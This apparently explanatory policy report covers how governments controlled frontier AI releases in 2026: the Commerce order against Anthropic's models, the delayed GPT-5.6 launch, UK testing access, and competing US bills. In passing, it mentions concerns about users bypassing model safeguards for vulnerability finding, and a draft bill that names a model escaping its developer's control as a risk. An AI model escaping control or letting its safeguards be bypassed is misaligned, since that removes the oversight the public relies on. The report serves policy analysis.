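On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, Fortune (2026) reported. It did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

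Anthropic said the government was worried that people could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC).

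The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never this broadly.

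Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI started with 20 partners and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that he also wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". According to Fortune (2026), the most capable version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers in OpenAI's own tests but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI rated it below Critical.

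The government lifted the restrictions in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The delay may not have set OpenAI back much, because the company had planned two more weeks of testing anyway.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its best models, and refusing would have been a considerable risk. Fear may not be the only reason OpenAI cooperated, though, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic.

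These episodes show that a government can act fast. But nobody published a standard that the models had failed, so other developers could not learn what to fix, and outsiders could not tell whether the decisions were about security or politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some people suspected that the administration had singled it out.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to require a company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so these powers are likely to matter mostly afterwards.

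### The model that Anthropic did not give to Britain

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, which had tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

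Anthropic's announcement said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. An official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have complied, but it declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the request came before its decision on Mythos 5.1.

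One can reasonably argue for giving defenders at home access first, and Anthropic used a similar argument when it restricted the first Mythos model. But a handful of British government testers pose little threat to American computers, and they might find a flaw that the Americans miss. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. METR did test Mythos 5.1 before release, though Anthropic could edit METR's summary.

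On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Other American companies could withhold a model without breaking British law.

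### Anthropic's draft bill

After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

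Independent evaluators would register with the department and check companies' models. Companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. This duty would improve on the evaluators' current contracts, because a company could not use its right to redact a public report to hide the danger from the government.

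The rest of the draft attracted heavy criticism. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, pointed out that the draft required no licence for evaluators, so they could compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Gujarat's audit firms had much the same incentive, even though the state certified them.

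There is a case for requiring a court hearing after an order that nobody could read or easily challenge. A judge would make the government show its evidence, and a hearing would make it harder to target a company because it had annoyed the president. But evidence about AI risk is often uncertain, and a department that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might not be able to do so until the catastrophe had begun. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6, and the government might have similarly limited evidence to show a judge.

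The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including those on third-party evaluation, so it could have displaced a law like the one proposed in Massachusetts. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

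| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | None; Anthropic circulated it | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates the models | Evaluators whom companies may pay | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No standards for evaluators | No | Approval before release | Yes |
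| How the government could stop a model | By persuading a federal court | By using a power to block dangerous models | By refusing approval | By an order from the Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Its supporters wanted uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as one put it in a statement from Obernolte's office. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill relies mainly on evaluation and disclosure, which suits a young science but lets each company decide what counts as safe enough.

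The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A published procedure that applied to every developer would be fairer than private requests. But the regulator would delay releases if it had too few experts, and a government could punish a company by stalling its application.

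The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Its sponsors outlined the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and then published a discussion draft. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and CAISI could require them to limit how fast their models' abilities grew. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three with support from both parties.

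The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more than METR's staff do, because companies could not choose or dismiss them. They might also become as deferential as the New York Fed's examiners were. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. At the 2026 pace of releases, companies would have released several generations of models by then.

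A broader objection is that the government may not yet know how to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an earlier federal proposal for relying on evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors that did not exist. The institute feared that Congress would override state laws long before the federal replacement worked. The three December bills avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place, but they would still need the evaluation methods and assessors.

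None of the bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances, but Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI and could veto them.

### The seven questions

| | Outside evaluators under the EU code | UK AISI | US government testers in 2026 | SAFE AI Act evaluators (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays them? | Their own organisations | The British government | The US government | The US government |
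| Who can dismiss them? | Their employers, though the company can choose others next time | The British government, though companies can withhold models | The US government | The US government |
| Who chooses the questions and the time? | The company, within the code's requirements | The institute, within the access it gets | Unclear; the government has not published a standard | The government |
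| What may they see? | Enough to test the model properly | Models that companies share before release | Models that companies share before release | Models before internal use and release |
| Who receives the findings unedited? | The company, which reports to the AI Office | The institute | The government | The government |
| Who controls publication? | Mostly the company | Unclear; access depends on agreements | The government, which has published little | Unclear |
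| Can a finding delay or stop a launch? | Only through the company or the Commission | Only by persuading the company | Yes, as in June 2026, through a request or an export order | Yes |

### Who would make the launch decision

SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Massachusetts bill and the White House accord all leave the launch decision with the company. The EU code does too, although the Commission could later order the company to withdraw the model. Under Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the company would decide unless the government intervened.

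The MONITOR Act is the only proposal that would clearly take the final decision on a release away from the company. The main difference is that if the regulator does nothing because it is busy, unsure or short of staff, an unapproved model stays unreleased under MONITOR but can go on sale under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. People who most fear an irreversible disaster will prefer MONITOR's rule, while those who worry more about delaying useful medicines and software, or about an official who plays favourites, will want the government to have to act and give reasons to stop a release.

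Under the SAFE AI Act, a company would still choose when to propose a launch, but its model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the launch. The Act would also cover internal use, which matters because a rule about releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.
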